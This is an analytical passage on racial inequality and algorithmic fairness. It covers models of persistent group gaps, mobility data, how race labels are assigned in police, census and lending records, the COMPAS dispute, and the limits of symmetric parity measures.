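The ratio has gone up and down without a clear trend, while the gap in dollars has more than doubled. The 1989 ratio of nearly 18 may be a fluke, since the Black median more than doubled in the next three years, so the apparent progress since 1989 may be misleading. The survey interviews only a few thousand families, so the latest fall may also be partly noise, but it matches the income data. According to the Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026), median family income rose by 7 percent overall between the two surveys but fell for Black families.

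These figures cannot show that anyone is discriminating now, because parents pass wealth to their children and a gap can outlast its cause by generations. *Wealth of Two Nations* (Derenoncourt et al., 2022) estimates that white Americans had about 60 times as much wealth per head as Black Americans in 1860 and about six times as much in recent years. In a simulation where both groups had saved at the same rate and earned the same returns since the end of slavery, the ratio was still about three to one. A very unequal start and inheritance can therefore explain part of today's gap without any cycle.

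Neighbourhoods do not fully explain racial income gaps either. In *Race and Economic Opportunity in the United States*, Chetty, Hendren and colleagues followed nearly the whole population through government records from 1989 to 2015. Black children were less likely than white children to rise above their parents' income rank and more likely to fall below it. Black boys grew up to earn less than white boys who had lived on the same city block, attended the same school and lived with two parents of similar income, education and wealth. There was no such gap among girls. Residential segregation alone cannot easily explain why only the boys fall behind.

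### How a gap can survive equal treatment

Samuel Bowles, Glenn Loury and Rajiv Sethi show in *Group Inequality* (2014) that the gap between groups might not close even if every employer stopped discriminating. Their mathematical model follows two groups over many generations and assumes away the usual explanations: ability has the same distribution in both groups, employers pay everyone in the same job the same wage, and nobody lacks the money for training.

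Each young person trains for a skilled job if the extra pay is worth the cost. The cost is lower for more able people and for those who know many skilled adults, who can explain, for example, how to apply to college or what an engineer does all day. The extra pay shrinks as skilled workers become more common.

The model describes segregation with a number η (the Greek letter eta), which runs from 0 to 1. A fraction η of a person's contacts come from their own group, and the rest come at random from the whole population. If sᵢ is the skilled share of group i and s is the skilled share of everyone, then the skilled share among the group's contacts is

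σᵢ = ηsᵢ + (1 − η)s

When η = 0, both groups have the same mix of contacts and therefore the same training costs, so any gap disappears in one generation. When η is above 0, children in the less skilled group know fewer skilled adults and face higher training costs.

What happens next depends on how much contacts matter. Let k be the number of percentage points by which a group's skilled share rises when the skilled share among its contacts rises by one point and pay stays the same. When the groups are close to equal,

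next generation's gap = k × η × this generation's gap

Wages drop out of the formula because they are the same for both groups. A small gap shrinks if kη is below 1 and grows if it is above 1, so the threshold level of segregation is η = 1/k. If k is less than 1, small gaps fade however segregated the society is.

Suppose the groups are the same size, 55 percent of one and 45 percent of the other are skilled, and k is 1.5. The threshold is 1/1.5, or about 0.67. If η is 0.8, the skilled share among the first group's contacts is 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 50 = 54 percent. That is four points above the average, so the group's skilled share in the next generation is 1.5 × 4 = 6 points above the average, or 56 percent. The other group's share falls to 44 percent, and the gap grows from 10 points to 12.

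| Generation | Gap with η = 0.8 | Gap with η = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 points | 10 points |
| 1 | 12 | 6 |
| 2 | 14.4 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 17.3 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 20.7 | 1.3 |

Nobody in either society treats anyone unfairly, and the two differ only in who knows whom.

One result of the model fits American history better than this example does. A large gap can persist at a level of segregation low enough for small gaps to fade. This can happen when having almost no skilled contacts is a serious obstacle, but a few more make little difference to someone who already has many. The United States began with a very large gap, so inequality there may last even if segregation does not exceed 1/k.

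In the model, integration can eventually lower training costs for both groups if the disadvantaged group is a small part of the population. If that group is large, integration can raise costs for both and leave the society with fewer skilled workers overall.

Bowles, Loury and Sethi prove what is possible under their assumptions. Whether the United States is above the threshold depends on k. The dissimilarity index cannot be used to measure η, because people who live in the same neighbourhood may not have the same friends.

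### Evidence that contacts matter

*Changing Opportunity* (Chetty, Dobbie and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence for the model's central assumption. It links census and tax records for 57 million children born between 1978 and 1992, and compares each child's household income at age 27 with the parents' income when the child was a teenager.

Children did better when employment was higher specifically among parents of their own race and class in their county, even if their own parents had stayed in work. A good local job market might explain this by helping parents and children alike, so Chetty and colleagues looked at families that moved to places where parental employment was rising. Children who moved before age eight gained more than those who moved as teenagers, although both groups entered the same job market as adults.

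They then asked whether the benefit came from money, such as better-funded schools, or from people. Children's incomes were much more closely related to employment among the parents of children in their own school year than among the parents of children a year or two older or younger. Everyone in a school shares its budget, but Facebook data showed that people have more school friends in their own year than in any other. This suggests that the benefit comes through social contact, as in the model of Bowles, Loury and Sethi. Social contact also explains how two groups in the same county can have different prospects.

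### From unequal results to the meaning of a category

The claim that unequal results give racial categories their meaning has the least direct support. It is plausible and fits Loury's point that people who see a racial gap often attribute it to what Black people are like. Rebecca Hetey and Jennifer Eberhardt tested something close to this in *Racial Disparities in Incarceration Increase Acceptance of Punitive Policies* (2014). They showed white voters in California photographs of prisoners and asked them to sign a petition to soften a harsh sentencing law. About half signed when 25 percent of the faces were Black, but only 27 percent signed when 45 percent of the faces were Black. The evidence is thin because the study had only 62 voters, and it concerns support for a policy more than the meaning of a racial category.

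A bolder version of the claim is that results can change the race that others ascribe to a person. Aliya Saperstein and Andrew Penner reported in 2012 that survey interviewers were less likely to record someone as white after that person had been in prison or on welfare. Rory Kramer and colleagues replied in 2016 that ordinary recording errors could produce the same pattern, so this part of the cycle remains an inference.

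Asian Americans are a harder case for the idea that economic results determine what a racial category means. Their median household wealth was $677,600 in 2025, by DeSilver's figures, more than twice the white median, so by this reasoning "Asian" should now be at the top of the ranking. Zou and Cheryan found that Asian Americans rank fairly high on perceived ability, but other Americans still treat them as foreign. Economic results seem to shape only part of a category's meaning.

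In both the wealth simulation and the model of contacts, gaps can persist without this step. But without it, the account would no longer explain why the categories themselves survive. If unequal results stopped giving "Black" its meaning, the word might come to name a culture with an unusual economic history, much as Jeffers imagines.

### Is it really class?

William Julius Wilson argued in *The Declining Significance of Race* (1978) that class had come to matter more than race for the life chances of Black Americans. Educated Black people were entering the middle class, while poorer Black people were stranded as industrial jobs disappeared from the cities. Omi and Winant answer that the Black middle class is fragile because it depends heavily on public-sector jobs.

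The newest mobility data partly support Wilson. The table shows the average household incomes at age 27, in 2023 dollars, that Chetty and colleagues calculated for children of lower-income and higher-income parents.

| Parents | Child | Born 1978 | Born 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower income | Black | $21,500 | $22,900 |
| Lower income | White | $34,500 | $32,500 |
| Higher income | Black | $30,600 | $31,800 |
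| Higher income | White | $44,900 | $45,700 |

Among children of lower-income parents, the income gap between Black and white children fell by 27 percent, from about $13,000 to $9,500. Over the same years, the gap between white children from richer and poorer families grew by more than a quarter, from about $10,400 to $13,200. By the end, the class gap among white children was larger than the racial gap among poor children. Changes in local employment largely explained these trends, while differences in parents' education, marriage or wealth did not. Wilson had pointed to the same cause in *When Work Disappears* (1996).

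The levels in the table fit the class-first view less well. A Black child born in 1992 to higher-income parents had a slightly lower household income at 27 than a white child born to lower-income parents. Household income depends partly on who is married, which may exaggerate the difference, but a theory that treats race as a by-product of class would not predict anything like it. Black children from the poorest fifth of families also made only limited gains. They became less likely to stay in that fifth, but their chance of reaching the top fifth did not change.

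These changes are large for a fifteen-year period. The cycle would be more credible with an account of when it weakens. Benthall and Haynes do not have one, but the employment findings provide it. A change in who has work can affect the next generation in either direction.

Adolph Reed and Walter Benn Michaels make a different objection in *The Trouble with Disparity* (2020). They accept that racism exists but think racial gaps are the wrong target. If the only complaint is that Black people are overrepresented among the poor, then a society with just as much poverty, spread evenly across races, would have nothing left to fix. They also point out that most of the racial wealth gap lies between rich white people and rich Black people. The analyst Matt Bruenig calculates that closing the gap between the bottom 90 percent of each group would leave more than three-quarters of the difference in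 average wealth in place.

In the mobility table, poor Black children gained about $1,400 and poor white children lost about $2,000, so more than half of the narrowing in the gap came from white children doing worse. Someone who looked only at the gap would have counted that loss as progress.

This objection is to using equality between groups as the goal, and it doesn't dispute the evidence about how the gaps arise. Reed and Michaels prefer redistribution and good jobs for working people of every race. That would probably help Black children too, since children's incomes closely follow employment among the adults they know. It would do much less to stop recruiters from passing over applicants because they have Black names.

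## How race labels enter a dataset

Any comparison of racial groups relies on records in which someone entered each person's race, and another recorder might have entered a different one. Benthall and Haynes propose treating each entry as an event in which one person assigns a category to another at a particular moment.

In Florida, for example, a state trooper who writes a traffic ticket picks one of six letters for the race the driver appears to be: W, B, I (American Indian), H, A or O. The ticket then goes to a court clerk. WLRN (2026), a public radio station in South Florida, found at least seven cases in which clerks in Palm Beach County had changed someone's race from white to Hispanic in the court record. The race labels in a dataset would therefore depend on whether a researcher used the tickets, which record the trooper's opinion, or the court files, which record the clerk's.

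### What a label can measure

Hanna and colleagues recommend that fairness researchers use Wendy Roth's scheme, which separates several things that a dataset's "race" column might contain. They list the research topics that each one suits. The questions in the table's last column apply those lists to fairness.

| Dimension | Usual way of recording it | A fairness question it suits |
|---|---|---|
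| Racial identity | Open question about how people see themselves | Does a social network limit the reach of Black political organisers? |
| Racial self-classification | Box that a person ticks on a form | Does a medical model miss disease more often in some groups? |
| Observed race, from appearance | Observer's first impression | Do police search some drivers more readily than others? |
| Observed race, from interaction | Observer's judgement after hearing an accent or learning a surname | Do landlords or employers turn some applicants away? |
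| Reflected race | "What race do most people think you are?" | Do applicants believe that a lender discriminated against them? |
| Phenotype | Skin colour, hair texture, facial features | Does face-analysis software make more mistakes on darker skin? |

One person can have a different entry in each row. A man might look white to a patrol officer, sound Hispanic to a landlord on the phone and tick "Black" on a form. Hanna and colleagues warn that a measure from the wrong row can misstate a disparity. Suppose officers are more likely to search drivers they perceive as Hispanic. A study that used the drivers' own answers would count Latino drivers whom the officers took for white as Hispanic, and would probably understate the gap in search rates.

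### Forms and the federal standard

American forms mostly take their racial and ethnic categories from Statistical Policy Directive No. 15, a federal rule the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in 1977. It set out five groups: American Indians and Alaska Natives, Asians and Pacific Islanders, non-Hispanic Blacks, non-Hispanic whites, and Hispanics. The rule binds federal agencies, but large companies and schools copied it. A 1997 revision gave Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders their own category, moved Hispanic origin into a separate ethnicity question, and let people choose more than one race.

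In March 2024 OMB merged the two questions again, into a single question with seven categories, including Hispanic or Latino and, for the first time, Middle Eastern or North African. Mickel (2024) points out in *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness* that the government had previously counted people from that region as white, although many do not see themselves that way. A lender that used the old categories could not have checked whether it treated Arab Americans worse than other applicants counted as white.

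OMB gave agencies five years to comply and later extended the deadline by six months, to September 2029. In December 2025 the government's chief statistician said the Trump administration was reviewing the new categories. While agencies are changing over, a woman from a Lebanese family may be recorded as white in one federal dataset and Middle Eastern in another.

People also change their own answers. In *America's Churning Races* (2017), Carolyn Liebler and colleagues linked the 2000 and 2010 census responses of 162 million people and found that about 6 percent gave a different race or Hispanic origin in 2010. Most people who had identified as non-Hispanic white, Black or Asian did so again. Changes were much more common among American Indians, people of several races, and Hispanic people answering the race question.

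The Census Bureau then processes the answers, which can change a person's recorded race again. The count of multiracial Americans rose from 9 million in 2010 to 34 million in 2020. The sociologists Paul Starr and Christina Pao attribute most of this rise to new procedures for coding what people wrote beside the boxes. Someone who ticked "white" and wrote in a Latin American origin could be counted as belonging to two races.

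### Labels that officials assign

In criminal justice, an official usually assigns the race label. *Testing for racial bias using inconsistent perceptions of race* (2024) reports that the highway police of Arizona, Colorado and Texas all told the researchers that their race data came from the officer's own judgement.

Officers' judgements of drivers' race vary by state. *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* (2017) looked at drivers whose surnames belong overwhelmingly to people who identify as Hispanic. Officers had recorded 79 percent of these drivers as Hispanic in Arizona and 70 percent in Colorado, but only 37 percent in Texas. In late 2015, journalists exposed the Texas practice of recording Hispanic drivers as white, and the number of drivers with these surnames whom officers recorded as white fell sharply that December. Drivers' appearance had not changed in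 a month, so the earlier labels must have reflected how the agency recorded race.

NCJA's *How Latino and Hispanic ethnicity data are stored* describes a review of 14 sites in which only 30 percent of record systems kept Hispanic ethnicity separate from race. The others recorded it in the race field or left it out.

The best measure of how often justice records mislabel race comes from linking them to Census Bureau data, which mostly contain what people or their families reported. *Race and Ethnicity (Mis)measurement in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* finds that the two sources disagree for 17 percent of criminal defendants and 10 percent of prison inmates. In a presentation of the same research, *Race and ethnicity in the justice system*, Mueller-Smith (2024) estimates that official figures since 2010 have understated the incarceration rate of American Indians and Alaska Natives by 46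 percent. Agencies copy one another's mistakes, and their staff have reasons not to amend existing records.

Most of these disagreements involve people whom the census data list as Hispanic, Asian, Pacific Islander or Native. Labels for Black and white defendants seem more reliable, which is somewhat reassuring for research on these two categories, the ones that matter most to Benthall and Haynes. In hospitals, administrative databases record the race of non-white patients incorrectly more often than that of white patients, according to *Role and Use of Race in AI/ML Models Related to Health* (Were, Li and colleagues, 2025).

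Inconsistent race labels can help researchers test for bias. *Testing for racial bias using inconsistent perceptions of race* compares repeated stops of the same drivers, whom one officer recorded as white and another as Hispanic. Police were more likely to search or arrest these drivers when they recorded them as Hispanic. Comparing stops of the same person removes many of the differences that complicate comparisons between people. The method requires labels that record officers' perceptions, because replacing them with each driver's own answer would remove the inconsistency.

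### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is software that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. Its developer, Northpointe (now Equivant), sold it to courts across the United States. Defendants answer a questionnaire, and the software, which does not use race as an input, gives them a score from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of people whom Broward County, Florida, had assessed in 2013 and 2014. It matched them to court records by name and date of birth and checked who had a new arrest within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives these counts for Black and white defendants:

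| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, medium or high score | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, medium or high score | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| New arrests among those with a medium or high score | 63% | 59% |

The false positive rate is the share of people without a new arrest whom the software had marked as a risk. It was 45 percent for Black defendants (805 of 1,795), nearly twice the white rate. The false negative rate, the share of people with a new arrest whom the software had marked as low risk, was much higher for white defendants. ProPublica also found that Black defendants were 45 percent more likely to get a medium or high score than white defendants of the same age and sex with similar criminal histories and later arrests.

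Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the charge of racial bias. The company based its defence on predictive parity, meaning that a given score should imply the same chance of a new arrest whatever the defendant's race. The last row of the table roughly supports this defence. The company also objected to ProPublica's choice of samples. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* replied that ProPublica had used the most complete data each statistical technique allowed.

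Both sides had their arithmetic right. In 2017 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published a formula that connects the quantities they were arguing about:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − false negative rate)

Here p is the share of a group with a new arrest, and PPV is the share with a new arrest among those the software marked as a risk. In ProPublica's data, p is 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants, so the first factor is 1.06 and 0.65 respectively. Even if PPV and the false negative rate were the same for both groups, the Black false positive rate would be about 1.6 times the white one. Unless its predictions are perfect, a score cannot have equal PPV, false negative rates and false positive rates across groups with different arrest rates.

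*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) points out that those arrest rates count arrests rather than offences, and so depend partly on where police patrol. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica also kept too many people with new arrests in its two-year files. This inflates the arrest rates but does not change the false positive and false negative rates.

Nobody in the original dispute asked about the race labels. ProPublica took them from the Broward County Sheriff's Office, which sorted defendants into Black, white, Hispanic, Asian, Native American and Other. Jeff Larson, one of the reporters, later told Hanna and colleagues that he did not know how the sheriff's office had assigned them. Deputies might have asked defendants their race, judged it by appearance or copied it from an older record. Benthall and Haynes argue that researchers should examine this process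 as closely as the risk score.

Of the 6,172 defendants in ProPublica's main statistical sample, 3,175 were recorded as Black and 2,103 as white, which leaves 14 percent for all other groups. Yet about a quarter of Broward County's residents were Hispanic at the 2010 census. Hispanic residents may have been arrested less often, but deputies may also have recorded many of them as white. The Miami Herald estimated from surnames that Florida's prison database misclassifies Hispanic inmates as white.

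Such errors would probably not overturn ProPublica's finding, since the gap between 45 and 23 percent is so large. They matter more for *The Biased Algorithm* (2019), which uses the same data to argue that COMPAS is unfair to Hispanic defendants, because "Hispanic" is the least reliable label in the file.

Researchers still use the COMPAS dataset to test new fairness methods. *Differential Adjusted Parity for Learning Fair Representations* (2025) acknowledges the heavy criticism of the data but uses its race labels as the sensitive feature.

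### What a wrong label does to a gap

The pattern of errors in race labels matters more than their number. Suppose a lender approves 400 of its 1,000 Black applicants and 600 of its 1,000 white applicants, so the true gap in approval rates is 20 percentage points, but its records list 100 of the Black applicants as white.

| Black applicants whom the lender records as white | Approval rate, recorded Black | Approval rate, recorded white | Gap |
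|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400/1,000 = 40.0% | 600/1,000 = 60.0% | 20.0 points |
| 100 approved applicants | 300/900 = 33.3% | 700/1,100 = 63.6% | 30.3 points |
| 100 refused applicants | 400/900 = 44.4% | 600/1,100 = 54.5% | 10.1 points |
| 100 at random (40 approved, 60 refused) | 360/900 = 40.0% | 640/1,100 = 58.2% | 18.2 points |

The lender made the same 2,000 decisions in every row. Random errors in the race labels shrink the gap a little because they make the two recorded groups more alike. Errors that depend on the outcome can increase or reduce the gap by half.

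A dishonest lender could produce the third row by relabelling people it had refused. The deputy director of the Florida Immigrant Coalition told WLRN that missing data on race and ethnicity in traffic enforcement reflected either poor training or an attempt to mask bias. The second row could arise without dishonesty if clerks tended to see successful people as white.

### Does success change the label?

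Saperstein and Penner think something like this happens. Their finding about prison and welfare comes from a national survey that began in 1979 and followed the same people for decades. Until 1998, interviewers ended most rounds by recording each person as Black, white or other, and about one person in five received different labels in different years. The finding about prison and welfare held even for people whom an earlier interviewer had recorded as white.

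A hypothetical survey illustrates Kramer and colleagues' objection about recording errors. It covers 10,000 people whom almost everyone sees as white and 10,000 whom almost everyone sees as Black. Interviewers tick the wrong box for race 2 percent of the time, at random, regardless of whether the person has been to prison. Between two interviews, 1 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second go to prison.

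In the first round of interviews, interviewers label 9,800 people from the first group and 200 from the second as "white". Of these, 98 from the first group and 20 from the second go to prison. At the second interview, 96 percent of those who stayed out of prison are labeled "white" again, compared with 82 percent of those who went in. The gap arises because people whom the first interviewer mislabeled were more likely to go to prison, though it looks as if prison changed how interviewers saw people.

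*Still Searching for a True Race?* (2016), Saperstein and Penner's reply, objects that calling an interviewer's label a mistake assumes each person has a correct race. This is a fair objection when observers sincerely disagree about a person's race. But accidentally recording a category the interviewer didn't intend is an error on any theory of race, because the label doesn't reflect how anyone saw or treated the person. It is hard to tell sincere disagreements from recording errors using the survey alone.

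Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher controls what people see. In *Looking the Part* (2011), Jonathan Freeman and colleagues showed people computer-made faces that ranged from typically white to typically Black, some in a business suit and some in a janitor's overalls. People were more likely to call a face white if it was shown with the suit and Black if it was shown with the overalls, and the clothes mattered most for ambiguous faces. Even when people chose "white" for a face shown with overalls, they tended to drift towards "Black" with the mouse on the way.

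Names also signal social status. In *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?* (2017), S. Michael Gaddis asked people to guess a person's race from a first name. They were less likely to guess Black for names like Jalen and Nia, which are popular with highly educated Black mothers, than for names like DaShawn and Tanisha, which are popular with less educated ones. This makes hiring experiments that use names to signal race harder to interpret, because the names that signal race most clearly may also signal a poorer family.

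Signs of status influence the race that people ascribe to others, at least when other clues are weak. It is less clear how much this distorts real datasets. The effect is probably small for most Black and white Americans, because observers rarely disagree about their race. It could be much larger for people near the boundaries of a category, for whom official records are also most often wrong.

### Annotators and software

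Photograph datasets rarely include how the people pictured identify their own race, so someone has to assign a label by looking at each face. Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, tested whether these labels are consistent across datasets. They took four datasets that use the same four categories (Black, white, East Asian and South Asian), trained a program on each to reproduce its labels, and then ran all four programs on the same faces. The programs' labels differed substantially, and more for some categories than others. Among faces that a human annotator had labelled white, the labels matched most often for blond people, so high agreement can be a sign of a shared stereotype.

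Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used software to assign a perceived race to nearly 200 million images of people in a collection that developers use to train image models. They trained the labelling program only on pictures that three other AI models labelled the same way. Two human annotators then checked 648 images. Their agreement with each other was 0.65 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and their average agreement with the program was 0.64. The program agrees with a human about as well as a second human does, but two humans often disagree, especially over who is white, Latino or Middle Eastern.

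Girrbach and colleagues could still use these labels to find that, in the collection, people who look Black or Middle Eastern are linked with crime-related content more than chance would predict. A viewer's impression is a suitable measure here because viewers, and models that learn from the images, have only the picture as evidence of race.

Banks have the opposite problem, since they know their customers' names and addresses but often not their race. American law long restricted lenders from collecting it outside mortgages, in order to prevent deliberate discrimination. Regulators who want to check for discrimination therefore estimate race with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census data on surnames and places:

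P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results still need scaling to add up to 1. The formula assumes that, within each race, surname is unrelated to where people live.

In the city from the segregation example, River is home to 60 percent of Black residents and 10 percent of white residents, while Hill is home to 10 percent of Black residents and 60 percent of white residents. Suppose that 40 percent of people with a certain surname are Black and 60 percent are white. For River, the method multiplies each of these percentages by the share of that group living there, which gives 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for Black residents and 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for white residents. The estimated chance that a River resident with this surname is Black is therefore 0.24/(0.24 + 0.06), or 80 percent. For a Hill resident with the same surname, it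 is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.36), or 10 percent.

The method works because the city is segregated, and it is least reliable for people who live where few others share their race. If an analyst gives everyone the label of their more likely race, Black residents of Hill with this surname are labeled white. If Hill is also the richer district, these are the Black applicants most likely to get loans, so mislabeling them makes the gap look larger, as in the second row of the lender's table. Jiahao Chen and colleagues reported this kind of overestimate in mortgage data in *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2019). The analyst can avoid the cut-off by using the probabilities directly, so that such a person counts as one-tenth Black, but the result can still be biased.

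In 2013 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau relied on estimated race to detect disparities in car loans. In *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, Dong and Wang (2026) distinguish whether an estimate measures a disparity well from whether anyone has the standing to decide what another person is. They write about gender but note that many of their arguments may carry over to race. They advise estimating only where it can help against discrimination in a way that other reasonable means cannot, and limiting the harm. An audit that publishes one figure for a whole bank fits that advice better than Facebook's use of online activity to sort people into "ethnic affinity" groups for advertisers.

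Even supporters of estimating race have to ask some people their race to check the estimates. Upturn's *Imperfect Inferences* (2022) compared inferred race with the answers of Uber users who had agreed to share their race.

### How fairness papers choose their categories

Fairness researchers usually inherit a label from one of these sources and then change it again. Abdu and colleagues read 60 conference papers and found none that used the exact census categories. Four of the papers used more than one set of categories, and only one of those four explained why. One paper reported results for seven groups, then five, then two, without saying whether it had moved Asian and Hispanic people into "Other".

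Authors gave mostly practical reasons. Some kept the categories already in their data, and others merged small groups to get more stable statistics. Some fairness algorithms accept only two groups, so researchers using them coded the privileged group as 1 and everyone else as 0. In one paper, the data contained no sensitive characteristic, so the researchers used the first yes-or-no column they found. Readers can learn from such a test whether the algorithm runs, but they can't learn anything about race.

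Only 3 of the 24 papers with specific racial categories said what they did with multiracial people. One put them in a "mixed" group, one put them under "other" and one left them out.

These choices affect results. Mickel trained six versions of a simple program to predict reoffending from the COMPAS data, varying which racial groups the training data included. Overall accuracy stayed within one percentage point, but the false positive rate for Black defendants ranged from 34.8 to 41.6 percent. For Hispanic defendants it ranged from 15.8 to 22.8 percent, but that is a difference of only four people, since the percentages imply that just 57 Hispanic defendants in the test group did not reoffend.

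### Recording who assigned the label

Mickel's remedy is CIRCSheets, a questionnaire that the makers of a dataset fill in and publish with it. They state which categories they used and why, who decided each person's race, whether that person had any say, and what happened to people who fit several categories. When Mickel tried the questionnaire on the COMPAS data, the answer to who decided each defendant's race was "unclear".

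A single form for the whole dataset cannot show who assigned each label when different people supplied them, as the trooper and the clerk did in Florida. If a label is treated as an event, each one could carry a short note of who assigned it, when, and by what method. Adding these three columns to new data would take little work. For old data the information is often lost, but the next user would at least see from a blank that it is missing.

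When there is a choice of label, self-classification is a sensible default for most automated decisions. It lets people speak for themselves, and Dong and Wang object to predicting race mainly because prediction does not. The census also uses self-classification, so a lender can compare its applicants with the local population. The official whose decisions are under review does not assign the label, and applicants who fill in a form before the decision cannot be reacting to the outcome.

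A person's own answer may be a better race label than an observer's impression, even if discrimination depends on the race that others see. A lending program works from inputs such as income, savings and address, not the applicant's appearance. Those inputs reflect how hundreds of teachers, employers and landlords have treated the applicant over a lifetime, and no single observer's impression can represent all of theirs. Hanna and colleagues cite a comparison by Junia Howell and Michael Emerson in which self-identified race, in five categories, explained more of the inequality in income, housing and health than the alternatives did.

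Self-classification has weaknesses too. Some people decline to answer, often because they distrust the institution asking, and they may differ from those who answer. Self-classification is also the wrong measure for studying how a particular person treated someone they could see or hear, which is why the economist Evan Rose builds a model of discrimination on perceived race. Such studies need the observer's label alongside the person's own. For a Florida traffic ticket, that would mean keeping the letter the trooper entered for the driver's race even after a clerk corrects it, because the trooper acted on the race they perceived.

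## What parity measures assume about the groups they compare

A parity measure compares racial groups on the same terms, regardless of how the race labels came about. It is symmetric, meaning that its result stays the same if the groups are swapped. Symmetry is appropriate for a fair rule on the attribute view, but it is a defect on the status view because the measure does not account for which group already has higher status.

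### Two lenders with the same gap

Suppose two lenders, Ash and Birch, each receive applications from 1,000 white people and 1,000 Black people. In each group, 700 people would repay a loan, so a difference in credit risk cannot explain a difference in approvals between the groups.

| | Ash, white | Ash, Black | Birch, white | Birch, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 600 | 400 | 400 | 600 |
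| Approved among the 700 who would repay | 560 | 350 | 350 | 560 |
| Approval rate | 60% | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| Approval rate among those who would repay | 80% | 50% | 50% | 80% |

Both lenders miss demographic parity by 20 percentage points and equal opportunity by 30. The usual score is the size of the gap without its sign:

gap = |P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)|

If group 0 is white, the difference is +0.2 at Ash and −0.2 at Birch, but the absolute value is 0.2 at both. Ratio measures also ignore which group is favored. A common rule of thumb flags any group whose selection rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Since 40% is two-thirds of 60%, the rule flags the group with the 40% rate, whichever group that is. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) describes computing one such score and comparing it with a fixed threshold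 as standard practice.

Someone who holds the status view would start with what the applicants already have. White households typically have far more wealth than Black households, so a white applicant whom Birch refuses is more likely to have relatives who can lend the money. Other lenders' decisions also matter. Suppose every refused applicant tries one more lender, which decides independently.

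| Lenders tried | White applicants with a loan | Black applicants with a loan | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash, then another lender like Ash | 84% | 64% | 20 points |
| Ash and Birch, in either order | 76% | 76% | 0 |
| Birch, then another lender like Birch | 64% | 84% | 20 points |

Where most lenders resemble Ash, Birch makes the final result more equal. An audit of either lender alone still returns the same 20-point gap.

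The last column is also a parity measure, but it applies to the whole town instead of one lender. It is symmetric too, since a town with two lenders like Birch scores as badly as a town with two like Ash. So part of the complaint against parity measures is about how little an audit covers, and a wider audit could address that part without ranking the groups.

A wider audit would still leave out stigma. Ash's refusals fit an old belief that Black people are bad credit risks, and people who see the figures may take them as confirmation, much as Loury warns. Birch denies just as many loans to white applicants, but there is no comparable belief about white people for its refusals to reinforce.

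### Reaching parity by lowering the higher rate

Ash has several ways to close its gap.

| Change at Ash | White approvals | Black approvals | Gap | Total loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 400 | 20 points | 1,000 |
| Raise the Black rate | 600 | 600 | 0 | 1,200 |
| Meet in the middle | 500 | 500 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Lower the white rate | 400 | 400 | 0 | 800 |

All three changes get a perfect score on demographic parity. The one in the bottom row, which philosophers call levelling down, takes loans from 200 white applicants without giving any more to Black applicants. At Birch, the same remedy would refuse 200 more Black applicants, so a rule meant to protect a disadvantaged group would leave it with fewer loans.

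*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) contends that achieving parity often involves levelling down in practice, and that the field adopted strict equality as its default without defending it. Levelling down could happen, for example, when a lender uses software that maximises profit subject to a parity constraint. If approving more applicants in one group would cost the lender more in defaults than refusing more in the other would cost it in lost interest, the software will refuse more applicants in the second group.

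The philosophical objection is that someone who values only equality must prefer a world where everyone is equally badly off to one where some people are better off than others. Few egalitarians value only equality, and most can say that levelling down makes things better in one respect but worse overall. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* cites the philosopher Brown, who wants objectors to explain what "better in a respect" means before they rule this out. The status view also gives levelling down a little support, because rank is relative. If Ash's borrowers all bid for the same houses, having 200 fewer white bidders might lower prices for Black bidders, though this would not help a Black applicant who wanted the loan to open a shop.

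A fairly simple way to prevent levelling down, which that paper also recommends, is to set a minimum rate for every group. A regulator could require lenders to approve at least 75 percent of creditworthy applicants in each group. Ash would then have to raise its rate for Black applicants from 50 percent, and could not comply by treating white applicants worse. But this rule is also symmetric, because it would make Birch raise its rate for white applicants. A critic who objects only to levelling down therefore doesn't need an asymmetric rule.

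### Two kinds of swap

Hanna and colleagues object to treating racial groups symmetrically. In their view, group fairness criteria assume that these groups do not form a hierarchy, and so give everyone the same algorithmic treatment in a society that treats them differently. They draw on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who argues that standard ideas of equal opportunity overlook how group hierarchy is already part of the opportunities on offer.

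Lending illustrates Anderson's point. Suppose past discrimination has left Black applicants with smaller savings, so that only 500 of the 1,000 would repay, compared with 700 white applicants. A lender that approves 80 percent of the creditworthy people in each group satisfies equal opportunity exactly, even though it makes 560 good loans to white applicants and 400 to Black applicants.

Hanna and colleagues do not want researchers to stop calculating these statistics. They distinguish a parity criterion, which is an ideal for a system to meet, from disaggregated analysis, which reports results for each group and leaves the reader to interpret them.

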